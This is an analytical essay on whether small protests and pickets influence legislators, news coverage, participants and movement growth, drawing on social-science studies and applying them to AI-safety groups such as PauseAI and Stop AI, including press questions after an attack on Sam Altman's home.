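Protest can also change legislators' votes by changing who holds the seats. Daniel Gillion and Sarah Soule scored local protests for ideology and intensity and compared them with the results of every congressional election from 1960 to 1990. Liberal protests seem to have encouraged Democrats to stand, while conservative protests did less to encourage Republicans, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Protests Can Swing Elections* (2018). A picket is unlikely to have this effect unless a possible candidate sees it as evidence that there are voters to be won.

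The table shows what each group of researchers counted and how far they could establish cause.

| Study | What they counted | Outcome | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| British climate protests, 2017–2019 | Events | MPs' tweets and speeches | Fairly good for the timing of tweets |
| Belgian demonstrations (Walgrave and Vliegenthart) | Events and people, separately | Questions, cabinet decisions, laws | Moderate: protests came first, but chance didn't decide when they happened |
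| US environmental protests (Olzak and Soule) | Events | Hearings and laws | Weak: yearly figures |
| Vietnam War protests (McAdam and Su) | Events, their size and type | Number and direction of votes | Weak: the war affected both sides of the comparison |
| Civil rights and minority protests (Gause) | Reported events, by who took part | House votes | Weak: districts may have differed already |
| US women's protests (*Loud and Clear*) | Strength and clarity of the message | Attention in Congress | Weak: no chance variation in protest |

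The strongest evidence that protest changes legislators' votes is still the rainfall study of the Tea Party, whose rallies were far larger than a picket. Most of the large American protests that Gethin and Pons studied hardly changed public opinion or voting intentions, so legislators had little new reason to vote differently.

### Why the findings disagree

Some of the disagreement is about whether protests prompt legislators' attention or follow it. Walgrave and Vliegenthart describe two American studies with opposite results. In one, hearings on the rights of groups such as disabled and elderly people increased when protests did. In the other, women's protests followed congressional hearings instead of prompting them. The first study compared protests and hearings within the same year, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. The second used three-month periods to track which came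 first. But *Loud and Clear*, Fassiotto and Soule's study of women's protests from 1961 to 1995, found that strong, clear messages affected congressional attention. Counting protests without considering their messages may therefore miss the effects of some of them.

The effect of protest can depend on the stage of lawmaking. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) found that the American environmental movement directly affected whether Congress took up an issue, but not whether it passed laws. More attention in Congress was associated with more laws, however, so the movement may have affected legislation indirectly. In Belgium, protests affected the cabinet and legislation more than they affected parliamentary questions, probably because the government writes most of the bills that pass and questions are not a step towards a law. Where the government controls legislation, protesters may do better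 to aim at ministers than at backbenchers.

Protest also seems to work better when the public is already concerned. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters, in *The Public, the Protester, and the Bill*, compared protests, laws and polls about the country's most important problem in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States from 1974 to 2011. Legislatures passed more laws on issues that worried the public. Protest had no direct effect, except on social welfare. But on education, housing and unemployment, public concern had more influence on legislation when there was also more protest.

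If the same is true of AI, a picket will have the most effect when many voters already name AI among the country's main problems. A demand about jobs may also work better than one about extinction, because the three issues on which protest helped all affect people's daily lives.

Agnone also found that protest and public opinion reinforced each other in American environmental policy. But according to Climate Emergency Fund, he found a direct effect too: each protest reported in the New York Times made an environmental law 1.2 percent more likely to pass. Olzak and Soule had found no such effect for the same movement over many of the same years. With only a few decades of national figures, researchers can reach different answers by using different but reasonable methods.

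Finally, legislators may be responding to news coverage rather than to the protests themselves. Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues, in *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect*, studied parliamentary questions in Britain, France, Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands. When an issue's share of reported protests rose by ten percentage points, its share of questions later rose by about 0.13 points. The effect disappeared once they controlled for newspapers' overall coverage of the issue. Protests therefore led to questions only when they first led to more news about the issue, beyond reports of the protest itself.

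The police records for Belgium include protests that no newspaper covered. An increase in the protests on record did not lead to more front-page news about the issue. Questions in parliament also tended to be followed by news coverage and then by protests, so the influence runs in both directions. Protests in the study's other five countries drew about 10,000 people on average, and a picket is much harder to get into a national newspaper.

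### A picket outside a parliament

A parliament is a poor place to reach legislators as local representatives. The US Capitol is in the District of Columbia, which has no voting member of Congress, and the Palace of Westminster is in a single London constituency. The British climate study and Gause's research both concern protests in members' own districts, where a member can assume that many of the protesters are local voters. Thirty people outside Westminster might come from thirty constituencies, so each of their MPs would have only one constituent in the crowd. An MP would find it harder to ignore thirty constituents outside their local office.

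Picketers can partly solve this by going inside. Congressional offices keep databases of what constituents tell them, but picketers will not appear in one unless they also call, write or meet the staff.

Protesters can try to change a legislator's vote only when there is a bill. Without one, the most a member can do is ask a question, call for a hearing or start drafting legislation. In Britain, campaigners can also petition Parliament, which considers a debate on any official petition that gets more than 100,000 signatures, so a group of thirty might achieve more by collecting signatures than by holding signs.

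If a bill exists, picketers can ask members to sponsor it, and their choice of sponsor matters. *Friends or Foes*, a study of more than 12,000 environmental bills in Congress from 1973 to 1996, found that bills did better when the sponsor's environmental voting record was close to the middle of Congress. The member who comes out to greet the protesters may be their strongest supporter but not the best sponsor.

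One keen supporter is enough, though, to ask a question or give a speech. After local climate protests, British MPs who belonged to Parliament's climate change group increased their tweets more than other MPs did, and Labour MPs responded more than Conservatives. Heaney (2024) found signs that Democrats in the United States were similarly more responsive than Republicans to protests against nuclear weapons. A picket is therefore most likely to prompt a member who already agrees and needs an occasion to speak, such as a debate that week. AI campaigners in Britain already have such allies among the politicians who signed the letter to Google DeepMind.

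## News coverage of small protests and its effect on support

Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues found that protests prompted parliamentary questions only when they first led to more news about the issue. Most protests get no news coverage. In *Images of protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with reports in The Washington Post, The New York Times and three television networks' news. According to Wouters's *From the Street to the Screen*, the Post reported 6.9 percent of the 3,065 protests, The New York Times 3.0 percent and television 2.1 percent.

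Newspapers in smaller places tend to report a far larger share of protests. In Freiburg, Germany, the local paper reported 38 percent of protests, while national papers reported under 5 percent. A picket has less competition for coverage in a small city, but the leading AI companies and the legislatures that could regulate them are mostly in big ones.

### Crowd size and the chance of a story

Wouters matched 4,582 protests in the Brussels police archives from 2003 to 2010 with the evening news on Belgium's main public and commercial channels. Over six in ten of the protests were expected to draw no more than 100 people. About 11 percent of all the protests appeared on at least one of the channels.

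A protest that was average in other respects had a 4.3 percent chance of being reported on television if fewer than 26 people attended, and a 51 percent chance if more than 5,000 did. At the lower rate, a group would have to hold about 16 pickets for an even chance of appearing on television at least once, assuming that coverage of one picket didn't affect coverage of the next.

These sizes are what organisers or police expected, not the actual turnout. Newsrooms don't know the turnout when they decide whether to send a crew. Organisers who promise a big crowd may therefore get a camera crew, but Wouters points out that a miserable turnout can become the story.

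Local newspapers seem easier to get into. Oliver and Myers (1999), in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, used police and permit records to list 382 public events held in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1994, including concerts, fun runs and street parties as well as protests. They then searched the city's two daily papers for any mention of each event in the 15 days before or after it.

| People at the event | Number of events | Share mentioned in either paper |
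|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 19 | 5% |
| 6–15 | 35 | 9% |
| 16–30 | 62 | 29% |
| 31–99 | 86 | 28% |
| 100–499 | 86 | 28% |
| 500 or more | 55 | 75% |

An event with 20 people was as likely to get a mention as one with 400. If the same is true of protests, organisers who can count on 30 people gain little local coverage by bringing 100, but a group of five has good reason to look for ten more.

The figures are rough, though. Most records gave no crowd size, so Oliver and Myers often had to estimate it. They also counted even a passing reference as a mention. Once they allowed for the type of event, location and organiser, the smallest events no longer clearly did worse, but crowds of 500 or more kept their advantage.

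### What can make up for a small crowd

After size, conflict made the most difference to whether Madison's newspapers mentioned an event. They mentioned 52 percent of events that involved conflict and 28 percent of the others. Oliver and Myers counted an event as involving conflict if they knew of a dispute about the issue or the organisers, even if everyone present behaved well, so a lawful picket about AI would qualify. Disorder had no effect in Madison after accounting for other factors, but in Brussels, arrests, violence or blocked traffic raised the chance of a television report to 21 percent.

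Location also mattered, as only one in five events away from central Madison got a mention. Oliver and Myers attribute this partly to reporters' routines, since many reporters work from the same few public buildings. When protesters blocked the state legislature's chambers over an abortion bill, the first reporters on the scene were already in the building for another reason. Few reporters have a daily reason to be outside an AI company's office, so coverage of a picket there usually depends on a reporter deciding to make the trip.

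A small group can also act out its message. Wouters gives the example of Amnesty International supporters who dressed in orange overalls and imitated torture to demand the closure of the Guantanamo prison camp. In Brussels, a protest with this kind of performance had a 17 percent chance of a television report, about 12 percentage points more than a protest without one. The advantage was larger for small protests, but the performances didn't bring longer reports or a place in the headlines. PauseAI's mock trial outside Google DeepMind and its black box outside the European Parliament were both performances of this kind.

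Some activists have planned protests carefully to attract television cameras. Wouters retells the story of an anti-nuclear group that chose a weapons factory as its target, picked a summer day when news was likely to be slow, and phoned newsrooms to promise "violence" of some sort. One television station sent three crews. Five people jumped a fence to throw red paint at a wall, and two women stencilled six green doves on a wall before police arrested them. The protest made television with only seven people, but a group that rules out lawbreaking can't copy most of what they did.

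Organisers have less control over what else is in the news. In Washington, McCarthy and colleagues found that the best predictors of coverage were the size of a protest and how much attention its issue was already getting. Television coverage seemed to depend more on existing attention in 1991 than in 1982. PauseAI says its small protests get good coverage because the subject is relatively new. Another possible explanation, given the Washington findings, is that AI is already a big story. If so, small AI protests could keep getting coverage after the novelty wears off, for as long as AI stays in the headlines.

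The protest outside Anthropic on the day of its stock market debut benefited because reporters were already covering the debut. But reporters who come for another story may give the protesters' demand only a single line.

Frequent repetition can make a picket less newsworthy. Brown (2018), the editor of The Columbian in Vancouver, Washington, explained in *Protest coverage calls for news judgment flexibility* how the newspaper chose which protests to report. Liberal groups regularly picketed a congresswoman's local office, and Brown wrote, "We don't generally go." The paper did report rallies that a right-wing group held at two local colleges that week.

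In Madison, by contrast, annual events got more coverage than others (63 percent against 27 percent), probably in part because many were large and reporters could plan for them. A yearly protest may therefore keep its news value when a weekly one doesn't. This is a problem for Trazzi's advice to come every day, at least if the aim is publicity, and especially for vigils, since the Madison papers mentioned only one of five vigils but seven of nine rallies.

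Maney and Oliver (2003), in *Political Processes, Social Networks, and Local Newspaper Coverage of Collective Public Events*, studied 143 events in the same city in 1996. Earlier coverage of a group did not significantly improve its chance of getting its next event into the papers. It did help groups get longer and more prominent stories, but only when the event was connected to official politics, such as a bill or an election. A picket held on the day of a committee hearing by a group the papers had already covered would meet both conditions.

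### What the stories are about

News coverage may not help a protest if it leaves out the protesters' demand. Researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for reporting that focuses on what protesters look like, how they behave and whether they clash with the police, and neglects what they want and why. Journalists who report this way also tend to let officials and bystanders explain what the protest means.

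There is good evidence that British newspapers often follow the protest paradigm. Gruber examined 27,496 reports of domestic protests in eight national newspapers over 26 years and found that a stable majority of the reports presented protest in ways that researchers associate with the paradigm.

Many reports of protests discuss the issue behind them as well as the event. *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) classified 34 percent of 635 reports on protests in Washington as mainly about the event, 24 percent as mainly about the issue and 41 percent as a mix of the two. Only 27 percent of the reports showed a noticeable slant, and most of those favoured the protesters. Arrests, violence and counter-demonstrations shifted coverage towards the event and made a slant towards the authorities more likely.

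The results from Belgium are more favourable still. Wouters (2015), in *Reporting Demonstrations*, timed 564 television reports of protests second by second. On average, 58 percent of the time, or nearly a minute per report, went to the protesters' demands and the problem behind them, 35 percent to the event and 7 percent to people's personal stories.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A newspaper article that opens with a man in a robot costume and then covers his reasons in six paragraphs could count as an example of the paradigm under Gruber's approach, but would be mostly about the issue under Wouters's. When the pictures and the reporter's words differed, Wouters classified only the words. A viewer who remembers the costume and forgets the commentary may therefore have taken in less about the issue than his figures suggest.

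Belgium may also be an unusually good place to protest, because its strong public broadcaster devoted a larger share of each report to the protesters' issue than its commercial rival did. Jiménez-Martínez, Orchard and Herrada (2025) add that the traditional categories for identifying the protest paradigm miss important parts of news coverage, so researchers who look only for hostile patterns may overlook helpful ones.

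In Belgium, the event took up 32 percent of a typical news report on an orderly protest and 47 percent of one on a disruptive protest. But reports on disruptive protests were also about 31 seconds longer, and the extra time went to the disruption. They spent only about five seconds less on the issue, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Size mattered less, but small groups were at a disadvantage. The event itself took up about 30 percent of reports on the largest demonstrations and up to 40 percent of those on the smallest. A small lawful protest is also much less likely than a large one to get onto Belgian television, but if it does, the reporter will probably spend more time on its cause than on its appearance.

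Reports of AI protests vary in how well they convey the protesters' demands. The summary of Torrez's report on the lawful Dreamforce rally left out the call for a city AI emergency. Davis and TechSpot both gave Elliot Callender's terms for ending his hunger strike outside Anthropic. Two stories about one protest and a summary about another are too few to establish a pattern, but the reason for the difference may be that readers want to know when a hunger strike will end, and a reporter can't tell them without saying what the striker wants.

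Even then, reporters can misstate the demands. Davis presented Callender's alternative conditions as a list of demands, and The San Francisco Standard gave Reichstadter's demand a condition he hadn't set. These errors appeared in articles about one man and his reasons, so a picket with three demands and a page of background is very unlikely to get all of it across.

### Experiments on backfire

A story that does appear could still reduce support for the cause, as Ruthenis feared when he warned about first impressions. In *Testing the Attenuation of Protest Paradigm News Coverage Effects*, Gil-López, Ahmed and Taylor (2025) ran two experiments on reactions to unflattering coverage. They compared a news story that presented protesters as violent, unlawful and disruptive with a more balanced version. In the first experiment, the hostile version had negative effects regardless of participants'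 prior views. In the second, it made little difference once the researchers accounted for participants' ideology. The hostile version described conduct that a peaceful picket doesn't involve, so a reporter would have to misrepresent the picket to produce the same story.

Mannoni (2026), in *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore*, tested the effect of a real news story about climate protests aimed at artworks, a tactic that most people dislike. Activists carried out 60 such protests worldwide between May 2022 and August 2024, more of them in Italy than anywhere else. They generally used washable paint or weak glue that did no lasting harm. Mannoni surveyed 1,004 Italians in August and September 2024. A randomly chosen group read a 173-word news agency report, with a photograph, about activists who had targeted the Mona Lisa that January. The others read nothing about it.

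Everyone then answered questions about climate change, including how much it worried them, how they would vote and whether they would join a protest, sign a petition or share a post. They also chose whether to keep a one-euro bonus or give it to an environmental organisation.

People who read the article mostly disapproved of the tactic, but they were no less supportive of environmental protection than those who hadn't read it. They were slightly more willing to share posts about climate change, though this difference faded when Mannoni allowed for people's backgrounds and political views.

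Readers who approved of the tactic or weren't sure about it were more worried about climate change than the group that read nothing. This doesn't show that the article worried them, because approval wasn't randomly assigned, and people who approve of climate activists were probably more worried to begin with.

The main result suggests that people can dislike an attack on the Mona Lisa without turning against climate policy, so a picket of thirty people seems unlikely to reduce support for its cause by much. But the result doesn't address Ruthenis's worry about first impressions. Italians had been hearing about climate change for decades and about these protests for two years, so the article covered things they already had opinions about. The experiment was also designed to detect effects of around 10 percent, and could have missed a smaller loss of support.

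### Visibility and approval

Other research that Mannoni reviews suggests that peaceful tactics are generally better at changing attitudes, while violent ones get more coverage. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff called this the activist's dilemma, because the actions most likely to get attention are also the most likely to lose support. A lawful picket gives people little reason to turn against its cause, but most of them will never hear about it.

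The closest comparison to a picket in Mannoni's review is Bugden's study of how Americans reacted to climate protests. Democrats supported both peaceful marches and civil disobedience. Independents supported only the marches, and Republicans were the least supportive whatever the tactic. Bugden's work also suggested that backlash against climate protests might be rare. Gethin and Pons likewise found little political backlash against peaceful American protests.

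When Bugden published the study in 2020, AI did not divide American voters by party the way climate change does. If that is still broadly true, independents may be the best guide to how most people would react to an AI picket. Independents in the study were content with a peaceful march, but they might still be put off by a hunger strike or a blockade.

People also judge the same tactic differently depending on who uses it. In a February 2024 poll, 22 percent of Italians supported climate activists, while 77 percent supported farmers who were blocking roads. The climate campaign had gone on for longer, which may have made people less patient with it, but a general dislike of disruption can't explain such a wide gap. AI protesters might therefore gain more from having nurses or illustrators among them than from making their placards more polite.

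Activists who use extreme tactics can also make moderate ones look reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect. PauseAI could in theory benefit when Stop AI blocks a door, but only if people can tell the two groups apart, and in April 2026 many people had reason to confuse them.

### Questions for lawful groups after the attack on Sam Altman

Five days after the attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home, Goldman wrote a Fortune article about PauseAI and Stop AI whose headline called them "anti-AI groups facing questions". Both groups had condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. The suspect had also allegedly gone to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

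Most of the questions were about what he had posted online. In December 2025 he had written on PauseAI's chat server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had also joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him firmly that it would, he stopped posting there. Both groups had rules against promoting violence, but reporters asked them to account for a stranger who had used their websites.

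The previous November, OpenAI had told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that one of Stop AI's founders was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders in an internal dispute shortly before, and had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared. Reporters had better reason to question Stop AI about a co-founder than to question PauseAI about someone who had posted 34 messages on its server.

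The article also shows how violence by an outsider can change the coverage of a lawful protest. PauseAI US held its Capitol rally the same month. Goldman quoted Holly Elmore describing it as "democratic change through democratic means" and printed a photograph of her at a recent demonstration on Capitol Hill. But the article doesn't mention the treaty with China that the rally was meant to promote. The fear of human extinction comes up only where Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic, accuses the groups of radicalising young people. The article tells readers that PauseAI wanted to halt the most advanced AI but very little about why.

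Goldman also included the opposite view, from Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath. Lubrano warned that it was easy to confuse people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate or pause it. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of protest groups, and that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Readers who saw only the headline would know that both groups were facing questions about an attack, but they would have to read the article to learn that the two disagreed about breaking the law.

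Elmore said PauseAI already vetted its volunteers and kept tight control of its message to avoid association with extreme views. These precautions can influence how thirty people behave at a protest, but they did not stop a stranger from joining a public chat server. She expected the problem to shrink as people learned more about AI and found it harder to "paint [all of us] with one brush". Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said some members had become anxious about being linked to the attack. Such worries could reduce turnout even if the public thinks no worse of the group.

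Support for these groups shows no sign of a lasting collapse. Hundreds of people joined the San Francisco march in July, and tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in September. Both numbers might have been higher without the attack, and people who march or sign up are the least likely to have been put off. The attack may have done more harm among people who had barely heard of these groups before reading about the firebomb.

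## What taking part does to protesters, and whether small protests grow

A picket can change the people who attend it even if no newspaper reports it and no official notices it. The group gets stronger if they come back, bring friends or start lobbying, and may shrink if they go home discouraged. Most of the research on these effects concerns people who did something much more demanding than attend a two-hour picket.

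### Freedom Summer

During Freedom Summer in 1964, hundreds of American college students went to Mississippi to register Black voters. White supremacists murdered three civil rights workers there that June. The sociologist Doug McAdam later traced people who had applied to take part. He completed his follow-up in 1986, according to Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach For America*.

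McAdam compared 212 volunteers for the Mississippi project with 118 "no-shows", who had applied but didn't go. Both groups had been politically active beforehand, according to a summary of his results, *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008). Afterwards the volunteers were far more active than the no-shows, and they were still more active in the long run. Those who had kept in touch with other volunteers were the most active. Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties* adds that going to Mississippi was much more closely correlated with later activism than any other factor it lists, including the number of organisations people had belonged to beforehand.

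The volunteers also started full-time work later and earned less than the no-shows, partly because they looked for jobs in activism. More of them divorced, too. Milan's *Personal costs of activism* quotes McAdam's book, in which he called them "idealists in a cynical age". Some may not have seen the lower pay as a cost, since they had chosen the work.

Comparing volunteers with no-shows is much better than comparing them with the general public, because everyone in the study had wanted to go. But the two groups already differed when they applied. McAdam analysed the application forms of 720 volunteers and 241 no-shows and found that the volunteers belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had closer ties to other participants. They might well have stayed more active even if they had not gone to Mississippi. The follow-up also covered fewer than a third of the 720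 volunteers, and those who were still activists may have been easier to find.

### An experiment with students in Hong Kong

In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn and colleagues offered randomly chosen university students in Hong Kong money for a task that required them to attend a pro-democracy march. These students were more likely to attend a later march, but only if enough of their fellow students had also received the offer.

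Because the offers were random, existing enthusiasm can't explain the difference. Attending once can therefore lead people to attend again, at least when their friends come too. Persuading five flatmates to come to a picket may do more for later turnout than persuading five people who don't know each other. But the Hong Kong march was huge, and the city's political freedoms were at stake. An afternoon outside an AI company's office may be less memorable.

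### Pride, defeat and burnout

*The biographical consequences of protest and activism* (Vestergren, Drury and Hammar Chiriac, 2016) reviewed 57 publications and sorted the changes reported in them into 19 kinds, including divorce and changes in diet. Some east London residents who had campaigned against a link road came to see themselves as part of a global movement and joined anti-capitalist protests. One resident said the campaign had created a sense of community that had been missing for years. Other activists lost old friends who did not share their cause.

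Only six of the 57 publications had any data from before people protested, so most of this research can't show whether protest changed people or attracted those who were already changing. One of the better-designed studies, based on three rounds of interviews with Dutch and Spanish farmers, found that farmers who identified with other farmers were more willing to protest, and that protesting also made them identify with each other more.

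The most useful findings for AI groups are about how winning and losing affect protesters. German students who felt proud after a successful protest were more willing to protest again, because they had more faith that protest works. In London, anti-road protesters felt less powerful after police evicted them and felled a tree they were trying to save. When researchers interviewed 37 experienced activists, 18 described feelings such as discouragement, fear and disappointment. That probably understates the problem, since the interviews were unlikely to include people who had given up activism.

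If a group demands a worldwide pause at every picket, its members will never go home having won what they asked for. Over the years, they could burn out and give up. Smaller demands, such as a meeting or a published safety report, would give protesters an occasional success, but an organiser who chose demands only because they were easy would soon have little to be proud of. Organisers are probably more likely to burn out than people who come twice a year. Joseph Miller ran PauseAI's British branch largely by himself until about spring 2025.

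### What a two-hour picket can do

McAdam would not expect much from a single afternoon. He believes that the great majority of volunteer experiences have little impact, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Civic Impact of Youth Volunteerism*. He also studied people who had won places at Teach For America, which sends graduates to teach in poor areas for two years, and compared the programme's long-term civic effects with those of Freedom Summer. Two years is far longer than a summer, so length can't explain why Freedom Summer was so powerful. The danger, the shared cause and the friendships are more likely explanations.

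A lawful picket involves little danger, but it can still lead to friendships. Volunteers who stayed in touch with each other remained the most active, and the Hong Kong students came back when their friends had been there too. The drinks that PauseAI recommends after a protest may matter as much as the protest. The group might get much of the benefit from the drinks alone, but nobody has compared people who picket together with people who only meet socially.

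Many AI picketers later do more for the cause, but this is also weak evidence that picketing made them more active. Most were already very worried when they arrived, like the Freedom Summer volunteers who had belonged to several organisations before they applied.

### Do small protests lead to large ones?

Even if a picket turns its thirty participants into lifelong activists, the movement stays small unless others join. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wrote in the comments on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* that small protests are "the only way to get to big protests".

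Not every large protest grows out of a series of small ones. One commenter listed several that did not, including Tiananmen Square in 1989, Hong Kong in 2019 and the George Floyd protests. Another had been involved in protests for internet freedom and against a costly new railway station in Germany, knew some of the organisers, and remembered no series of small protests before the big ones. This commenter thought that large protests usually follow widespread news coverage and discussion on social media, that a movement that has not grown substantially for many months is unlikely to start growing, and that founding it early has little value.

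Elmore replied that she had been speaking loosely. Her main point was that movements very rarely begin with a huge protest, and that somebody has nearly always done the organising beforehand. The coalition behind the Women's March, which looked sudden, had a long history that included small demonstrations. Someone else pointed out that the railway protests drew on decades of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. The critic agreed that big protests have such preconditions, but said that these preconditions are mostly not years of small protests.

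By this point both accepted that large protests need preparation, but they still disagreed about whether pickets are a good way to prepare, compared with giving talks, building mailing lists or getting experts on television. Elmore said she would welcome a large AI protest if anybody knew how to hold one without building up to it. She had thought about attracting people with a concert but wanted to keep the protests earnest and focused on the message.

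Fridays for Future shows that a very small protest can grow. It began with one schoolgirl's sit-in in August 2018 and had become an international movement by the following spring. But because it grew so quickly, it offers little evidence that a picket that has stayed the same size for two years will grow.

### Why a protest can stay small for years

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, by Thane Ruthenis, includes a simple model of how protests grow. Some people will protest even if nobody else does. Others will join only if enough people are taking part, and they differ on how many is enough. Every protest can therefore draw in people who were waiting for a crowd of that size.

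Suppose 30 people will come to a protest regardless of how many others do, another 20 will come if an earlier protest drew at least 30, and 50 more will come if an earlier protest drew at least 50. The first protest then draws 30 people, the second 50 and the third 100.

Now suppose the 20 are slightly more cautious and want to see a crowd of 35 before they join. The first protest still draws 30 people, and so does every protest after it. Seventy others would have joined, but the crowd never gets big enough to attract them. If the organisers found five more people willing to go first, the next three protests would draw 35, 55 and 105.

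In this model, the critic is right that a picket stuck at 30 won't grow just because the organisers hold it again. But its size is a poor guide to how many people would join if conditions changed slightly. A frightening news story could make the 20 less cautious, and attendance would then jump after years without growth. As Ruthenis warned, such growth won't happen while most people have no opinion about AI.

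Some campaigners have tried to skip the early stages by asking people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others make the same pledge. This lets cautious people commit without going first. But pledging online is much easier than travelling to Washington, so the pledges may overstate how many would come.

### Nuclear accidents in Germany and Japan

Another commenter did not expect PauseAI's pickets to grow by themselves, but defended the group because an existing organization becomes valuable after a trigger event. The commenter's example was the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, after which Germany's strong environmental movement helped bring about mass protests while almost nothing happened in other countries.

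German opponents of nuclear power had been organising locally since the early 1970s, according to openDemocracy. HuffPost (2011) reported that 60,000 people demonstrated in Germany the day after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident. Organisers couldn't have assembled that many people from nothing overnight, so they must have planned much of this before the accident. The turnout shows how strong the movement already was, but Fukushima can't have been the only reason so many people came.

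The response to the 1986 Chernobyl accident is a better comparison because researchers looked at several countries. Sociology Lens' *Movements against nuclear power* reports that Koopmans and Duyvendak compared Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and found a substantial increase in anti-nuclear protests only in Germany. The amount of radiation that reached each country did not explain the difference. An accident evidently doesn't produce protests automatically, but Germany differed from its neighbours in other ways besides the strength of its anti-nuclear groups.

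Japan best shows that protests can grow without a movement ready in advance. Metropolitics' *After Fukushima* found a striking lack of established environmental organisations in the mass protests there. According to *A New Wave Against the Rock*, small groups of concerned people with no links to political parties organised the rallies instead. Their protests outside the prime minister's residence began in March 2012 and reached 200,000 people that summer.

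So new groups can build a mass movement within months if the public is angry enough. But the protests outside the residence did not begin until a year after the accident, and experienced groups might have organised them sooner. A year is a long delay for people who, like PauseAI, expect AI to advance quickly.

Rachel Shu (2025), in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI (AI Protest Actions #1)*, estimated about a one-in-three chance that an AI flashpoint would make millions angry enough to protest within the following two years. Shu thought it would most likely concern job losses or government surveillance, not extinction. If so, people might turn to a trade union or civil liberties group before PauseAI. The October 2026 walkouts suggest how this could happen, since Irreplaceable was only about two months old but had unions and climate groups behind it. Organisations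 that had prepared in advance did matter there, but few of them had prepared by picketing AI companies.

A group also has to survive until the trigger event comes. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asked what would happen to local chapters if PauseAI, which had money only until October, could not raise more. Volunteers can hold a picket without paid staff, but they may struggle if thousands of people join in a week.

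### Growth in London and San Francisco

PauseAI UK, whose attendance has reportedly doubled every seven months, expects AI progress to drive its growth. It also deliberately uses conferences to draw people to its protests, because people sign up for a conference more readily than for a protest. Shu counted about 60 people outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, many of whom may have been in London for PauseAI's training conference.

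The march of February 2026 was a coalition, and only about half of the 300 marchers came through PauseAI. If PauseAI's London protest in May 2024 drew close to 50 people, growth to 300 means the crowd doubled about every eight months. Counting only PauseAI's 150, the doubling time was just under 14 months. Working with other groups is a good way to grow, but PauseAI can't keep doubling its crowd by adding one partner at a time.

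PauseAI's San Francisco protests were still drawing about 25 to 40 people in early 2025, when Ruthenis's critics and supporters discussed them, although the group had expanded to more places. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race drew between 150 and 200 people. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, one of the speakers thought nearly everyone came because they knew someone else who was going, despite all the work put into flyers and promotion. Most of the marchers seemed to think AI was quite likely to kill everyone, but people with that view had mostly stayed away from earlier protests such as PauseAI's. The speaker wasn't sure what had changed, but suggested timing and branding.

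Elmore could point out that Michaël Trazzi attended a small PauseAI protest and went on hunger strike before he organised the march. She also spoke at the march, according to Transformer. The critic could answer that PauseAI's protests never grew into this march, because a new group attracted people PauseAI had failed to attract in almost three years. Many of them probably knew each other from the Bay Area's AI safety community, which existed before anyone picketed an AI company.

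Rising public concern is a third possible explanation, but it doesn't fit the dates well. The San Francisco marches of March and July 2026 came before Jacob Coxon's warning in September made the danger widely known. Weeks after the warning, only about two dozen people came to the October walkout outside OpenAI. Holding it on a weekday may have kept people away, and more than 100 rallied outside Anthropic in November. In Britain, PauseAI collected tens of thousands of sign-ups in September, which is some evidence that having a group in place helps, though not that pickets do.

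### What organisers could ask newcomers

Organisers could learn more by asking people at a large march whether it was their first AI protest, how they heard about it and how they know the people they came with, since the competing explanations predict different answers.

| Explanation | How newcomers got there | Where crowds should grow |
|---|---|---|
| Small protests build large ones | Through people who had been to earlier pickets | Cities with a history of pickets, even without major news |
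| News coverage comes first | Through the news or social media | Wherever concern rises, with or without earlier pickets |
| Existing groups matter after a trigger event | They saw the news, then found a group | Cities with an active group, but mainly after the event |

Counting the newcomers at a march would not show how much earlier pickets had contributed to its size, because picketers may have brought some of them, directly or through friends. Suppose 200 people march and only 30 of them have been to a picket before. If each of the 30 brought two friends, and each friend brought one more person, 120 of the 170 newcomers came because of somebody who had picketed. Organisers would still need to know whether the 30 had become active through the pickets or would have brought their friends anyway.

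Comparing cities has a similar weakness, because people start groups where many residents are already worried. PauseAI UK could avoid this by copying the Hong Kong experiment. It could choose half of its new sign-ups at random, invite them personally to a picket, and check six months later whether they were more active than the other half. With tens of thousands of people on its list, it would not need many of them to accept. It could also test whether having a friend there makes a difference by inviting some people alone and others with a friend.

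## Long vigils in the peace and anti-nuclear movements

Some people keep up a protest for months or years without expecting it to grow or succeed. Religious pacifists call this witness, which means standing publicly against a wrong whether or not that will stop it. If they are right that a vigil can be worth holding even if it changes nothing, evidence about votes and news coverage can't settle whether one was worth holding.

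### Witness and results

Wilmer Young (1961), a Quaker teacher, explained this view after being jailed for the first time, in his seventies. In the summer of 1959 he joined a vigil of about fifteen people at a missile site under construction near Omaha, Nebraska, and crawled through the fence. He told the judge that he wanted to make "a maximum protest" against humanity's descent into oblivion. "Immediate success is not the only criterion," he wrote, and pointed out that people who saw Jesus on the cross must have thought he had failed.

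Some AI protesters may think similarly. A critic who spoke to Guido Reichstadter before his hunger strike outside Anthropic came away believing he was fasting mainly because it felt like the right thing to do.

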